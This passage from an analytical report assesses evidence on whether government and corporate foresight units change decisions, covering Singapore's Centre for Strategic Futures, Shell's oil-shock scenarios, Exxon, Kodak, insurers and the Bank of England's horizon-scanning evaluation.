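The unit without them publishes its report in June. The prime minister welcomes it, and newspapers cover it for two days. The health ministry thinks the labour ministry should deal with the problem, the labour ministry thinks it is an immigration problem, and the finance ministry stopped accepting budget bids in May. Two years later the unit publishes an update. In year ten hospitals start closing wards, and the government pays agencies a lot of money to find nurses abroad.

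In the other government, the head of the civil service sponsors the work and gets it onto a committee's agenda in February, before the bids close. The committee makes the finance ministry responsible for the pension age and the health ministry responsible for nurse training. The health ministry tests its hospital programme against the unit's scenarios, finds that it won't have enough nurses and asks for more training places. A former member of the unit now runs the training budget and supports the request. The finance minister agrees to a trigger at 4.92 million workers.

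The trigger is reached in year four, 18 months before an election, and the finance minister may still refuse to act. The routes have not changed her share of the eventual loss, and if that share is small, waiting still suits her. But she now has to refuse in a meeting, with her name in the minutes, which makes delay a little less attractive. The nurse training, which lost her fewer votes, is already under way.

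### What the guidance rests on

This advice is plausible, but it comes almost entirely from units that were still running. The School of International Futures, which earns its income from foresight work, chose its eight countries from a list of 16 governments and the European Union. It scored the candidates from 1 to 5 on similarity to the UK, level of activity, innovation and influence on policy. The School acknowledges that the scores were subjective, and it based the initial selection on what it already knew about the countries. All eight scored at least 3 for influence, and three scored 5. Because the School chose them partly for their influence, the study can't show what produces it.

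The School's history of British foresight and its national timelines mention several closures, but the School didn't examine any closed unit as a case. That matters because a closed unit may have had the same routes to a decision as the units the School examined. The Prime Minister's Strategy Unit in Britain had about as much access as a unit can get, but David Cameron disbanded it in 2010.

George's four cases were Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures, the Flemish government's team, the European Commission's foresight work, and a centre within the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. He picked them because they did similar work in different places and at different levels of government. All four were operating. His evidence came from about six hours of interviews with six of their own experts, and from earlier research and his own experience.

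George thinks he had heard nearly all the recommendations by the end, because each case added fewer new ones than the last (13, 7, 4 and 3). But the last case still added three, so a fifth might well have added more. A unit that had failed might also have contradicted some of the recommendations. To keep his interviewees anonymous, George doesn't link any recommendation to a particular unit, so readers can't check which ones a unit had tried.

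Monteiro and Dal Borgo make the most modest claims of these authors, calling their proposals hypotheses to be tested. They wrote the paper in a project with PlanAPP, a planning and foresight centre that Portugal's government set up in 2021. The government had asked the OECD for best practices, and the project put PlanAPP in touch with practitioners in Spain, Lithuania, Flanders, Finland and Germany. Their review covers both successes and barriers, such as short-term thinking, a lack of specialist skills and departments that don't work together. Without a comparison, it can't establish how much difference removing any one barrier would make. Another barrier they list is that governments seldom evaluate foresight properly, which helps explain why the hypotheses remain untested.

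Maharjan's brief uses the same four headings as George's report (governance, capabilities, processes and practice) and repeats many of his recommendations, so the two shouldn't count as independent findings.

### Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures

Writers on foresight often cite Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures because it has nearly all of these routes. The government set it up in 2009, building on scenario work that the defence ministry began in the 1980s. According to the Centre, the aim was to bring longer-term considerations into the government's medium-term plans. In 2015 it moved into the Strategy Group of the Prime Minister's Office, which also handles planning across government. It had nine people working on futures in 2019, and George puts the team at 12 officers. Besides the permanent secretaries' board, it has a network of deputy secretaries and links to ministries'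 budget reviews. It also trains about 170 officials a year.

The Centre's staff scan for "emerging strategic issues". They identify a possible issue, ask agencies how ready they are for it, refine it with officials from several agencies and then pass it to the relevant ones "for awareness". The process therefore ends at what the first section called attention, and any decision is up to the agency. Staff also drop issues that agencies already know about and are responding to. This avoids duplication, but it means the process is not designed to push an agency that is responding too slowly. A shrinking workforce would probably not count as emerging, and Singapore's Strategy Group has a separate team for population policy.

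In its 2019 slides, the Centre describes three effects of this process. A warning about genetic tests sold directly to consumers prompted the health ministry to explore stronger limits on insurers' use of genetic information. Another, about doctored video and audio, led the law ministry to make sure that misinformation legislation would cover them. A third, about China's research ambitions, led to a deeper study of them. If this account is right, the law ministry's response was direct use, while the health ministry was still exploring and the China warning had led to more analysis. None of the three responses involved spending a lot of money now to prevent a loss in 15 years.

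These are the Centre's own claims, and the outside accounts do little to confirm them. The School calls Singapore's system influential, but the only Singaporean official it thanks by name is Jeanette Kwek, who headed the Centre. George interviewed two of the Centre's senior experts. Neither the School nor George includes confirmation from the health or law ministry. Maharjan says Singapore's experience shows that a high position in government significantly increases impact, and cites an OECD page on the Centre. The OECD's case entry describes the Centre's impact in one general sentence and gives no examples.

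The School also points out that Singapore recovered from the global financial crisis faster and more fully than other countries. It offers this as a sign of what foresight can do, but it doesn't compare Singapore with similar economies that had no such unit, and many other things affect a recovery.

The Centre's leaders have been more cautious about its influence than some of its admirers. In *Strategic Foresight*, Kwek and Parkash (2020) describe how it wrote short papers during the pandemic in the style of ordinary policy briefs, so that officials would find them familiar. Kwek and Parkash believe this led to richer discussion and sounder policy, but admit that it is always difficult to attribute a single decision to the Centre. Singapore is good evidence that a government can build the routes and keep them open for years, but much weaker evidence that they change what the government does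 about slow risks.

### Access or independence

A unit close to power hears what leaders are worried about. One of George's interviewees said that being in the Strategy Group gives the Centre a much better sense of which policy reviews are under way and which big questions the government is struggling with. The School also found that closeness to power affected a unit's influence, but it reports that line ministries often saw central units as remote from daily policy work. Similarly, the OECD says Finland's experience suggests that foresight can become slow and disconnected if one central body controls it too tightly.

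Closeness also lets leaders control what happens to bad news. In 1959 Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, commissioned a secret study of where the country would be by 1970 if it kept its current policies. The study predicted that Britain would be dwarfed by the superpowers, fall behind the six countries of the European Economic Community and struggle to pay for welfare and defence. In 1960 Macmillan withdrew it from discussion by the full Cabinet because it was so gloomy. The School judged the study right about everything except Northern Ireland.

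Independent bodies are harder to silence. Sitra, Finland's futures organisation, has its own fund and reports to parliament. The Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy is established by law, can choose its own subjects and publishes its reports. Neither body can require a minister to act on its findings.

The Centre for Strategic Futures (2014) described itself as being at the heart of government but with the freedom of a think tank. It may well be free to choose subjects that nobody considers urgent, but a government can tolerate that more easily than a finding that one of its main policies is failing. The Centre's published examples include no such finding. George wants units to be neutral and also good at politics, including lobbying to get issues onto leaders' agendas, and he calls this a tightrope.

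How much independence a unit needs probably depends on who else knows about the risk. Anyone can look up the birth figures behind a shrinking workforce, so a prime minister would gain little by suppressing a report on it. For such slow risks, a unit is more likely to lack access to decision-makers than independence. Independence matters more when the unit's analysis is the only source, as Macmillan's study nearly was.

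A government can also partly separate the two by letting an outside body publish what it likes and requiring ministers to reply. Finland has a similar arrangement with the roles reversed. The government produces a report on the future in each parliamentary term, and parliament's Committee for the Future responds to it. This at least makes it hard for either side to claim that it was unaware of a warning.

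## Do foresight units change what companies do?

Foresight units should be easier to study in companies than in governments, because companies have profit figures by which to judge them. Yet the World Economic Forum (2023), which supports the practice, says in an overview of the research that people have done "surprisingly little" to test its benefits. The few surveys mostly measure profit or innovation. Company histories get closer to actual decisions, but historians disagree about who deserves the credit.

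### A seven-year survey

For *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance*, Rohrbeck and Kum (2018) surveyed European multinationals about their foresight practices in autumn 2008. They then looked up the same firms' performance in 2015, because they didn't expect foresight to improve it quickly. They invited 467 firms with revenues above €100 million, and 135 took part. Of these, 52 gave incomplete or inconsistent answers, which left 83. They found profit figures for 70 of the remaining firms and market values for only 42, since many were not listed on a stock exchange.

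They compared each firm's need for foresight with the "maturity" of its practices, because a firm in a quiet market may need very little. Need is the higher of two scores, one for how complex the firm's surroundings are and one for how fast they change. Maturity covers three steps: perceiving (noticing signs of change), prospecting (working out what they imply) and probing (trying out a response, such as a prototype or a new venture).

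Managers answered 35 questions about these steps on a five-point scale. Rohrbeck and Kum averaged the answers for each step and converted each average into a level from 1 to 4. They took the lowest level as the firm's maturity, reasoning that the weakest step limits the whole process. A firm that spots trends well but doesn't try anything in response therefore gets a low score.

A firm that averages 4.2 for perceiving, 3.4 for prospecting and 2.9 for probing is at levels 4, 3 and 2, so its maturity is 2. If its need is 3, it falls one level short. Probing has 12 questions, so a total of 35 points gives an average of 2.92 and puts the firm at level 2. Just one more point on one answer would raise the average to 3 and make the firm a perfect match.

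| Practices compared with need | Rohrbeck and Kum's name | Share of firms in 2008 | Average profitability in 2015 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal to need | Vigilant | 36% | 16% |
| More than needed | Neurotic | 16% | About 10% |
| One level short | Vulnerable | 48%, together with the row below | About 10% |
| Two or more levels short | In danger | | About 9% |

Average profitability, measured before interest, tax and depreciation, was 12%. The market value of the well-matched firms had grown by 75% since 2008, compared with 25% for the whole sample. Firms with more foresight than they needed did worst on this measure, losing 6% of their value, and none reached the top fifth of its industry for profit. Rohrbeck and Kum suggest that such firms may lack persistence or fail to carry out their plans. But if these firms made up the same share of the 42 listed companies as of the whole survey,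 there were only about seven of them, and large losses at one or two could explain the result.

Rohrbeck and Kum also divided the firms in each industry into a top 20%, a bottom 20% and a middle group. Between 2008 and 2015, 40% of well-matched firms moved up a group, compared with 9% of the others. The percentages imply 20 well-matched firms, of which eight rose, 11 stayed in the same group and one fell. About 30 firms were well matched in the original survey, so about a third of them are missing from this comparison. Including them could change the result if some had failed or been sold to a competitor.

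### How far to trust the result

This evidence that foresight improves performance seems weaker than Rohrbeck and Kum suggest in calling it strong. One manager answered for each firm, usually someone in innovation, market research, product development or foresight, so some were assessing their own work. Most of the invited firms did not take part, and those that did were probably more interested in foresight than the rest.

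Rohrbeck and Kum ran no formal significance tests. They counted a difference as "significant" if it was larger than 15%, and in groups this small a handful of firms can produce a gap of that size. The gap between 40% and 9% is stronger evidence than meeting this threshold would imply. Fisher's exact test, applied to the counts implied by the percentages, indicates that chance alone would produce such a gap about 1% of the time or less.

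The bigger problem is that in 2008 the best performers were, on average, less well prepared than the worst. Rohrbeck and Kum take this as a sign that foresight needs time to work. Another possible explanation is regression to the mean, the tendency of firms that have a bad year to do better later. Firms in the bottom group also had two higher groups they could move into, while firms in the top group had none.

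A hypothetical example shows how much firms' starting positions could matter. Suppose that over seven years 40% of bottom firms and 20% of middle firms move up, regardless of their foresight. In a set of firms that is half bottom and half middle, 30% will move up. In a set with 10% at the bottom, 50% in the middle and 40% at the top, only 14% will. The first set's rate is about twice the second's only because its firms started lower.

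Regression to the mean probably doesn't fully explain the result, because it would bring weak firms back towards the average, and the well-matched firms finished above it. Of the ten well-matched firms that Rohrbeck and Kum describe as being at the top in 2015, four had already been there in 2008. Good general management could explain both the foresight and the profits. So could the mix of industries, because normal profit margins differ a lot between, say, retail and telecoms, and share prices were crashing in late 2008. The sample of 70 firms is too small to compare firms in the same industry that started from the same position.

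Even if the effect is real, it is an effect of foresight practices, not of foresight units. Among the ten successful firms, a healthcare company had a global foresight unit and a fragrance maker had a central one, but a food producer relied on research into customers' tastes. Despite its name, the probing score measures how a firm organises foresight, for example whether it has links to research and development, and not whether the firm has tried anything new.

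Profit is also a poor guide to how a firm handles slow-moving risks. The successes in the study include malaria-detection apps, sugar-free chocolate and cars for younger drivers, all of them new products. The closest case to a slow threat is one of the failures, a chemicals supplier that earned 40% of its revenue from graphite electrodes. It failed to see that they would become a cheap commodity, and it fell from the top of its industry to the bottom. But seven years is short for this kind of risk, and a company can do very well over that period by ignoring one.

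### Finding opportunities and raising objections

In *Corporate Foresight*, Rohrbeck and Gemünden drew on 107 interviews at 19 multinationals, including Deutsche Telekom, Volkswagen and Philips, to identify three roles for foresight teams. As an "initiator", the team finds ideas for new products. As a "strategist", it helps to choose new fields of business. As an "opponent", it challenges what the company is already doing, which is the role needed when a threat to the business develops slowly.

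The opponent was also the role people talked about least. Rohrbeck and Gemünden counted the remarks that described each kind of effect: 263 for the initiator, 217 for the strategist and 51 (just under 10% of the total) for the opponent. This is a crude measure, and people had reason to dwell on new products because the study was about innovation, but the imbalance is still large.

Some of the remarks concern real decisions. After its American sales dropped, Volkswagen sent 23 managers to live and work in Los Angeles for 18 months. They stayed with customers' families and interviewed community leaders. The company then introduced three new models in the United States, and a similar project in China led to four. Volkswagen used this work directly, but the team was temporary, its members came from departments such as sales and research, and the company already knew it had a problem. At one firm,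 an interviewee credited foresight with a move to smaller engines that colleagues had thought was crazy.

The most promising arrangement was a team of six full-time staff at a company that Rohrbeck and Gemünden don't name. The team attended presentations of new research projects, milestone meetings and reviews, and told the engineers when competitors or customers had moved on. Its regular place in these meetings resembles the reserved agenda slot that the guidance for governments recommends. Foresight managers and the people who used their work rated this way of challenging projects a success.

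Rohrbeck and Gemünden knew that foresight staff might exaggerate their own influence, so 42 of their interviews were with people who used the results. However, 19 of those 42 were at Deutsche Telekom, and they interviewed no users at three companies. All 19 companies did foresight work of some kind, so the study can't show what would have happened without it.

Newer work has mostly measured outcomes such as innovation climate and firm performance, rather than decisions about threats. Wach, Schwarz and von Held (2025), in *Corporate foresight for the benefit of corporates' innovation climate*, surveyed 147 senior managers. Strength in perceiving, and especially in prospecting, was associated with a better climate for innovation, while training managers to think about the future helped only where prospecting was weak. *Managers' foresight matters*, a study of Swedish computer-programming firms,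 found a moderate correlation between managers' foresight and their firms' performance, though managers at successful firms may simply have more time to think ahead.

### Shell before the 1973 oil shock

Individual companies are the best place to look for effects on decisions, and nearly everyone cites Shell. In the popular account, told in strategy+business, scenario planning alerted Shell's managing directors to the 1973 energy crisis, the 1986 oil price collapse and the fall of the Soviet Union before they happened. Shell's own history of its scenarios (Shell, 2013) includes the "1973 oil shock scenario success" among its case studies.

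The warning came from a standing foresight unit in Shell's Group Planning department in London. According to the Harvard Business Review (2013), two planners, Ted Newland and Henk Alkema, had sent the first oil-price scenarios to senior executives by mid-1971. Pierre Wack, who had come from Shell's French company, presented scenarios to executives that June. The historian Turnbull says in *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’* (2022) that the presentation did little to get them to act.

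The planners then studied the oil-producing countries one at a time. Saudi Arabia had huge reserves but could not usefully spend much more money, so it had little reason to pump faster. Indonesia could have spent the money but had limited reserves. No country had both plenty of oil and a pressing need to sell it, while demand in America, Europe and Japan was growing quickly. The planners concluded that supply would tighten and prices would jump, probably around 1975, when the producers' price agreement with the oil companies was due for renegotiation.

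Wack took this to Shell's top management in September 1972. He also presented scenarios in which oil stayed plentiful, to show how much luck that would take. One needed three miracles: enormous discoveries in every region at once, producers willing to run down their reserves for money they couldn't use, and no wars or accidents. Wack says in his Harvard Business Review article (1985) that these scenarios got the managers' attention because they destroyed assumptions that many of the managers relied on.

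Management then decided that Shell would use scenario planning in its central offices and larger operating companies, and would informally warn the governments of the main oil-consuming countries. Neither decision cancelled a refinery or a tanker. Over the next few months, Wack found that "no more than a third" of the company's critical decision centres were really acting on the scenarios. He had good reason to overstate their influence, so this low figure is probably one of the more reliable claims about the episode.

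In 1973 the planners tried again. They told exploration managers that they were about to lose most of their concessions, and told refiners and shippers that theirs was about to become a low-growth industry. Demand was booming, and Wack recalls that many executives were reluctant to slow the building of refineries and tankers. He thinks the new scenarios worked because they addressed managers' deepest concerns, but adds that Arab producers' supply cuts that October soon convinced anyone who still had doubts. This makes it very hard to separate the effect of the scenarios from that of the crisis.

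The forecast was good but incomplete. Madureira (2014), another historian, points out that the planners expected trouble from 1975 onwards and a price of about $5 a barrel by then. They did not foresee the sudden fourfold rise, or the inflation and recession that followed. Still, Shell's price expectations had risen sharply in two years. Michael Jefferson, who joined Shell as chief economist in January 1974, recounts in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022) that in a January 1971 paper Shell could not conceive of oil above $2.75 by 1975, while its highest scenario of January 1973 had the price reaching $6.15.

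Turnbull notes that other oil companies, like Shell, warned governments about shortages. James Akins, who ran the fuels and energy office at the US State Department, reached much the same conclusion by studying recent history and talking to people he knew in the Middle East. Madureira says Akins got little support from his own department and less from the White House. So people could see the crisis coming without a scenario team, and the unit's contribution at Shell may have been to get the warning heard.

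Wack presented to Shell's top management 13 months before the 1973 oil crisis, but a new oil facility typically took about five years to bring into service, so Shell could hardly have reshaped its refineries in time. Any advantage must have come mostly from how quickly its managers understood the crisis and adjusted afterwards. Wack says Shell gave its national companies more freedom to make their own decisions because the planners had shown that the shock would affect each country differently. This may well be true, but a proper test would compare Shell's investments after 1973 with those of BP or Exxon.

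Historians disagree about how much the scenarios affected Shell. Turnbull reports that Bretton Fosbrook doubts they affected the company's operations, and attributes the method's fame to business schools and to colleagues who later sold management advice. Turnbull thinks Wack's papers show that the forecasts did influence the company. Madureira also believes they changed how management thought, which would be indirect use.

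In *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), the historian Jenny Andersson argues for a third view, that Shell used the scenarios to persuade governments, the public and its own managers that multinational oil companies still had a role. If she is right, warning the governments was close to the purpose of the exercise rather than a side effect. Her view fits Turnbull's evidence that Shell encouraged the British government to save energy, partly in the hope of discouraging further nationalisation of oil.

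One big decision that can be traced to Shell's planning unit lost the company money. A 1971 scenario gave coal and nuclear power a much larger share, and Jimmy Davidson, the head of planning, later recalled that the planners' work had "resulted directly" in investments in both. In 1973 Shell bought half of Gulf's nuclear reactor business. According to Jefferson, Shell eventually concluded that nobody could build the reactor profitably at realistic prices, and Gulf bought back the half Shell had bought in 1981. Admirers of the 1973 scenarios seldom take this investment into account.

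### Climate research at Shell and Exxon

The oil shock built up over several years, but the crisis itself was sudden and the planners could give it a rough date, so climate change is a better test. Shell's planners were again early in some respects. Jefferson reports that their January 1977 scenarios suggested solar panels might cost only a tenth of their 1985 price by 2000, but would have no major impact before the first few decades of the 21st century. The prediction about impact was about right.

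In 1974, however, Shell's planners were interested in alternatives to oil mainly because they worried about the cost and reliability of oil supplies, and warming had little to do with it. Andersson found almost nothing in the scenario archives about the environmental effects of burning fossil fuels, and concludes that the scenarios did not deal with carbon dioxide until the late 1980s. Jefferson says Shell first issued a study called "The Greenhouse Effect" in April 1986. Andersson attributes a confidential 1988 report, which may be a later version of that study, to Group Planning.

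The 1988 report did not deny that fossil fuels were responsible for the coming climate disturbance. It suggested that the industry should work out its part in dealing with it, and argued that "the issues are ones that only governments can tackle". Andersson thinks knowledge of the subject stayed within a restricted circle in Group Planning. By then the planners had fallen out with management over their belief that the age of dependence on cheap fossil fuels was ending. Shell remained mainly an oil and gas company.

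In 1977 James Black, a senior scientist in Exxon's research division, told the company's management committee that burning fossil fuels was the most likely way people were changing the climate. In a written version the following year, he suggested that hard decisions about energy might become necessary in five to ten years. Exxon paid for serious research, including fitting a tanker with instruments to measure carbon dioxide in the air and the sea. Its scientists' projections of warming later proved largely accurate.

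Exxon's leaders therefore had a good early warning from their own employees. They cut back the research in the 1980s, and at the end of the decade the company joined the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group that opposed mandatory limits on emissions. Andersson counts Exxon among the oil companies that other historians have shown actively produced doubt about climate change. ExxonMobil rejects this account and says its critics have picked misleading extracts from documents that show its scientists shared the uncertainties of the time. The argument is mostly about what the company told the public, and nobody disputes that it kept investing in oil and gas.

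Shell and Exxon make a rough natural comparison because they sold the same products and faced the same threat. Shell had the most famous foresight unit in business and Exxon relied on its laboratories, but both stayed in oil. The unit may have affected how Shell talked about climate change. Andersson found no evidence in the scenario archives that Shell had tried to dismiss early warnings, though she says it remains possible. The comparison counts against the idea that Exxon's problem was the lack of a foresight unit, though two companies are too few to prove that such a unit makes no difference.

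Shell's planners did eventually take up climate change. In E&E News' *An oil giant predicted future warming — but missed the virus*, critics complained that it had become the centre of the scenario work, and that the team seemed to have missed the threat a pandemic posed to demand for oil.

### Kodak and digital photography

Kodak had plenty of foresight about digital photography, although Rohrbeck and Gemünden mention it as an example of why companies need foresight. One of its engineers, Steven Sasson, built a digital camera in 1975. After Sony announced an electronic camera in 1981, Vincent Barabba, Kodak's head of market intelligence, carried out a large study of the threat with the chief executive's support. By Barabba's later account, his team looked at the cost of the equipment, the quality of the pictures and how well the devices would work together, and concluded that digital photography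 could replace film but that Kodak had about ten years to prepare.

This was a market research team answering a particular question, not a standing foresight unit. But it gave a very good warning of a slow threat, with a cause, a rough date and a list of things to watch. Senior managers received the warning. Kodak spent heavily on research into digital technology, but film stayed at the centre of the business. As late as 1996 the company launched Advantix, a new film format. Kodak filed for bankruptcy protection in January 2012.

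People still argue about what Kodak's mistake was. By 2005 it sold more digital cameras in the United States than any of its competitors, which doesn't seem to fit the usual story that managers could not bring themselves to damage a very profitable product. Willy Shih, who had run Kodak's consumer digital business, later argued that the problem was economic. Good film was so difficult to make that few companies could do it, while any electronics firm could buy the parts for a digital camera. On this view, Kodak could have moved faster and still lost most of its profits.

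Fujifilm complicates Shih's argument. It lost the same film business but survived, largely by using its knowledge of chemistry to expand into medical products, cosmetics and materials for screens. To find similar opportunities outside cameras, Kodak needed somebody to ask what else a film company could do. Even an accurate study of digital photography might not have revealed them.

### Insurers

Large insurers have some of the longest-running teams of this kind. Munich Re, a German company that insures other insurers, set up a group of geoscientists in 1974 to study natural hazards. Swiss Re has published an annual report on emerging risks since 2013, drawing on signals its staff send in. These teams are permanent, and they warn the underwriters, who decide what to insure and at what price.

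Insurers have an unusual advantage in responding to slow-moving risks because most property policies last a year. If a foresight team warns that floods are getting worse, an underwriter can raise the price at the next renewal, limit the cover or stop offering it. Pricing risk is an insurer's main business, so it can respond without giving that business up. However, a published list of emerging risks shows only that a team has been scanning. Evidence that the insurer used the team's work directly would be a price or an exclusion that an underwriter changed because of the team's warning.

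A company may also respond to a warning without reducing the risk. An insurer with good foresight may sensibly withdraw from a flood plain, but the river will still flood, and householders will bear the losses that the insurer would have covered.

### Adding to the business or giving something up

Each of these companies had some possible responses that added to what it already did and others that would have required it to shrink or abandon something profitable.

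| Warning | Source | What the company added or adjusted | What happened to the main business |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oil shock (Shell, early 1970s) | Standing foresight unit | Warned governments and invested in coal and nuclear power | Many executives resisted slowing expansion |
| Climate change (Shell, 1980s) | Standing foresight unit, according to Andersson | Studied the problem and looked to governments | Continued |
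| Climate change (Exxon, from 1977) | Research scientists | Paid for research, then cut it back | Continued |
| Digital photography (Kodak, 1981) | Market intelligence staff | Developed and sold digital cameras | Film stayed at the centre for years |
| Natural hazards (insurers) | Standing specialist teams | Can change prices and cover each year | Pricing risk is the main business |

Shell's unit got quick agreement when it proposed talking to governments, but met resistance when its scenarios implied building fewer refineries. The unit, the managers and the forecast were the same in both cases, which makes this contrast more informative than a comparison between companies. The source of the warning therefore explains little here. The difference was how much the people who had to respond would lose by doing so. The water company's chief executive, who bore only a fifth of the loss, had the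 same problem.

How soon a threat is expected also matters, though its effect is hard to separate from that of cost. Shell's planners warned of something they expected within about three years, while Black at Exxon and Barabba at Kodak warned of changes a decade or more away. Perhaps Exxon and Kodak would have acted on a nearer threat. But the insurers deal with hazards that will worsen for decades, and their annual contracts turn a distant problem into a series of small decisions with deadlines. Few oil companies or camera makers can divide decisions about their main product in this way.

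A foresight unit might still help by staying involved after it delivers its warning. *Four decades of business scenarios*, a review by a veteran futurist, concludes that scenarios influenced company decisions where the team stayed together to put what it had learned into practice. This fits the example of the six people who kept attending research meetings. It also suggests that a unit can offer managers more by helping to build the new business than by only warning that the old one is in trouble, which is the job most units have.

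Companies that carry on after a warning may also be serving their shareholders, who don't need any particular company to last for ever. If a product has only 20 years left, the best policy for shareholders may be to keep selling it, invest very little and pay out the profits. Continued sales of film or oil are therefore weak evidence that managers ignored a warning. New long-lived plants are stronger evidence, because a manager who believed the forecast would expect them to lose money. That reasoning fails for climate change, because most of the damage falls on people outside the company, so a new oil field can be an excellent investment even for a company that fully accepts its scientists' forecasts.

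## What do evaluations of public foresight units find?

Public bodies have no profits by which to judge their foresight work, so evaluators mostly ask the people who do the work whether it helps. A few have also sat in on meetings, read planning documents or questioned officials in public. They have found a lot of competent analysis and many keen staff, but very few decisions that anyone can trace to the foresight work.

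### The Bank of England

The most thorough of these evaluations covers the Bank of England, the UK's central bank. In December 2023 its board, the Court of Directors, asked the Bank's Independent Evaluation Office (IEO) whether horizon scanning was informing decisions. The IEO published its answer, *IEO evaluation of horizon scanning*, in June 2025.

The IEO team spoke to more than 75 staff and interviewed 21 outside organisations with scanning functions, including other central banks, intelligence bodies and private firms. It ran two staff surveys and several focus groups, observed staff and committee meetings, and read ten years of the Bank's material on AI and geopolitics. The Bank had no agreed definition of horizon scanning, so the team wrote one. It covers fundamental changes that could reshape the problems the Bank faces, and excludes routine risk monitoring.

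Each part of the Bank decided whether and how to scan. Teams that set a time limit most often looked two to five years ahead, which is short for a slow-moving risk, though the limits ranged from one year to 100. Managers found it hard to say how much the scanning cost, but thought it was not much.

Scanning informed the Bank's policy work more than its own strategy. One senior committee on bank supervision received regular updates, and staff had written scenarios for the Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system. Only one bank-wide executive committee, the Executive Risk Committee, discussed horizon scanning. The evaluators found little sign that directorates used it in their planning, and the Bank did not use it to draw up its overall strategy. An exception was a 2019 report on the future of finance, which considered what the next decade might mean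 for the Bank's agenda, tools and skills.

These findings show which committees had scanning on the agenda, but not what any committee did differently afterwards, because the evaluators chose to examine structures and processes rather than judge individual decisions. That choice is understandable for an internal office reviewing powerful committees, but it makes it hard to answer their main question, which was whether scanning effectively supports decision-making.

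Both surveys went to people who produce scanning work, and they generally felt they had the knowledge to do it. Most senior leaders were content with their own areas' products. In the AI and geopolitics case studies, the team studied how well information moved around the Bank and found a rich range of work that was poorly connected. The team had ten years of papers, so it could have run a tougher test by following an early warning about AI through the minutes to a policy or a budget line.

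The Bank also had no central foresight unit, so the evaluation can't show what one would add. Most of the outside organisations did have a central team, usually very small, often only two people. They told the IEO that such teams helped with coordination, skills, efficiency and challenge. But the IEO had picked these organisations because they had established scanning functions, which raises the same selection problem as the School of International Futures' study of governments. The IEO left the question open and suggested a pilot project that could include a small coordinating team.

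The evaluation was more independent than most, because the team reported to the chair of Court and not to the managers whose work it was reviewing. But the team was the Bank's own evaluation office, and its outside adviser and four expert panellists all came from the foresight field. One of them was Jeanette Kwek of Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures. People with that background can recognise good practice, but they are less likely to ask whether the practice is worth having. All nine recommendations were about doing horizon scanning better or more widely, and none was for the Bank to record what happened to a warning after it was given.

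### What the Bank did next

The Bank of England accepted the recommendations on the day the evaluation came out. Its response, *IEO horizon scanning evaluation* (2025), adopted the IEO's definition and announced that a senior sponsor was already in place. It also promised a Horizon Scanning Working Group, co-chaired by senior leaders, to write a strategy, train staff and build a shared library of past work. The Bank did not commit to any full-time staff.

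The working group had until the end of March 2026 to complete a trial project. The group was to consider aligning the trend analysis that staff prepare for the Financial Policy Committee with the analysis they prepare for the Prudential Regulation Committee, which oversees the supervision of individual banks and insurers. It would then explore scenarios that both committees could use. The Bank planned to review the group early in 2026 and again at the end of the year.

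There is little public evidence of results so far. The Bank of England's (2026) annual report for the year to February 2026 has one sentence on the evaluation in its account of Court's oversight, which says that the IEO had published it and the Bank had accepted the recommendations. The same account describes visible changes that followed a 2024 review of the Bank's forecasting. The comparison is a little unfair, because the forecasting review was a year older and the scanning trial was not due to finish until a month after the accounts closed. In *Broadening Future Perspectives at the Bank of England*, Koay, Lewis and colleagues (2026) describe how the Bank built up its longer-term scanning, but two of the four authors had been on the IEO team, so the article isn't an independent check.

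Parliament's Treasury Committee has accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach to AI, one of the two case-study subjects. According to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026), the Bank disagreed and pointed to its scenario analysis and simulations. But an organisation can analyse a risk while still waiting to act on it. The Bank could have given a better answer by listing its warnings about AI, with dates, and what it did about each.

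### The British government

The British government's horizon-scanning programme began with an internal review by Jon Day, chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee. Day's team consulted senior officials, policymakers and scanning staff through workshops, questionnaires and meetings. The UK Government's *Review of Cross-Government Horizon Scanning* (2012) describes duplicated work done in isolation, and reports a belief that leaders who are not open to challenge ignore the results.

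Day was blunter in December 2013, when he told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2013) that much of the earlier work had no particular customer and that people who might have used it often couldn't understand it. He said analysts threw finished work "over the wall" to policymakers, with no arrangement for follow-up. He had expected to find a shortage of trained people but instead found a failure to direct the work and use it.

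Day's testimony is useful because he had received such work as a policy official. But he also had a reason to describe the old system as a mess, since he now led its replacement. He told MPs that 11 months was too early to judge the new system. A senior academic had told him that governments had tried to revive this kind of work nine or ten times since the 1950s and had failed every time.

At the same session, an MP asked how much work the government's Horizon Scanning Centre did for departments. Sir Mark Walport, the chief scientific adviser, said it had trained more than 100 officials in about 18 months and that more than 530 people had used its toolkit, but he wondered whether this was a useful metric. When asked whether any department was missing out, he consulted a chart on which every department had a tick in at least one box.

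The committee also heard from outside practitioners, including a Shell executive, in October 2013, questioned the minister and the Cabinet Secretary in January 2014, and reported that May. The UK Parliament's *Flawed ‘horizon scanning’ programme an ‘echo chamber’ for Government views* (2014) summarises its complaints that the programme was secretive, lacked clear ministerial oversight, and had set up new bodies made up entirely of civil servants.

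A committee of MPs thought the older Foresight programme, in the Government Office for Science, did excellent work. It attributed the programme's "relative lack of impact on policy" to the office's location in the business department, away from the centre of government. That may be right, but the committee had long wanted to move the office and didn't compare the programme with a similar unit at the centre. Day's explanation, that nobody had asked for much of the work and nobody followed it up, would apply wherever the office was based.

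*Government horizon scanning* (2014), from the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, contains the government's reply. The government refused to move the office, though it had already merged the two central scanning teams. Its examples of progress were mostly further analysis, on subjects such as big data and population change. The example closest to direct use was a new group of directors from several departments, which was to take forward recommendations on countries that tighten control of their natural resources. The government did not name any decision the group had made.

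The committee also recommended that the Government Office for Science regularly review scanning in every department. The government declined, saying it was more efficient to step in when someone identified a problem. Regular reviews might have produced the evidence of use that Walport didn't have.

### The US Coast Guard

The US Coast Guard is a harder test for foresight because its foresight work is long-established and well regarded. Government Executive's *Federal Foresight Community of Interest Turns Five* (2019) calls it probably one of the two strongest federal agencies at foresight outside defence. The Coast Guard's scenario programme began in 1998 and took the name Evergreen in 2003.

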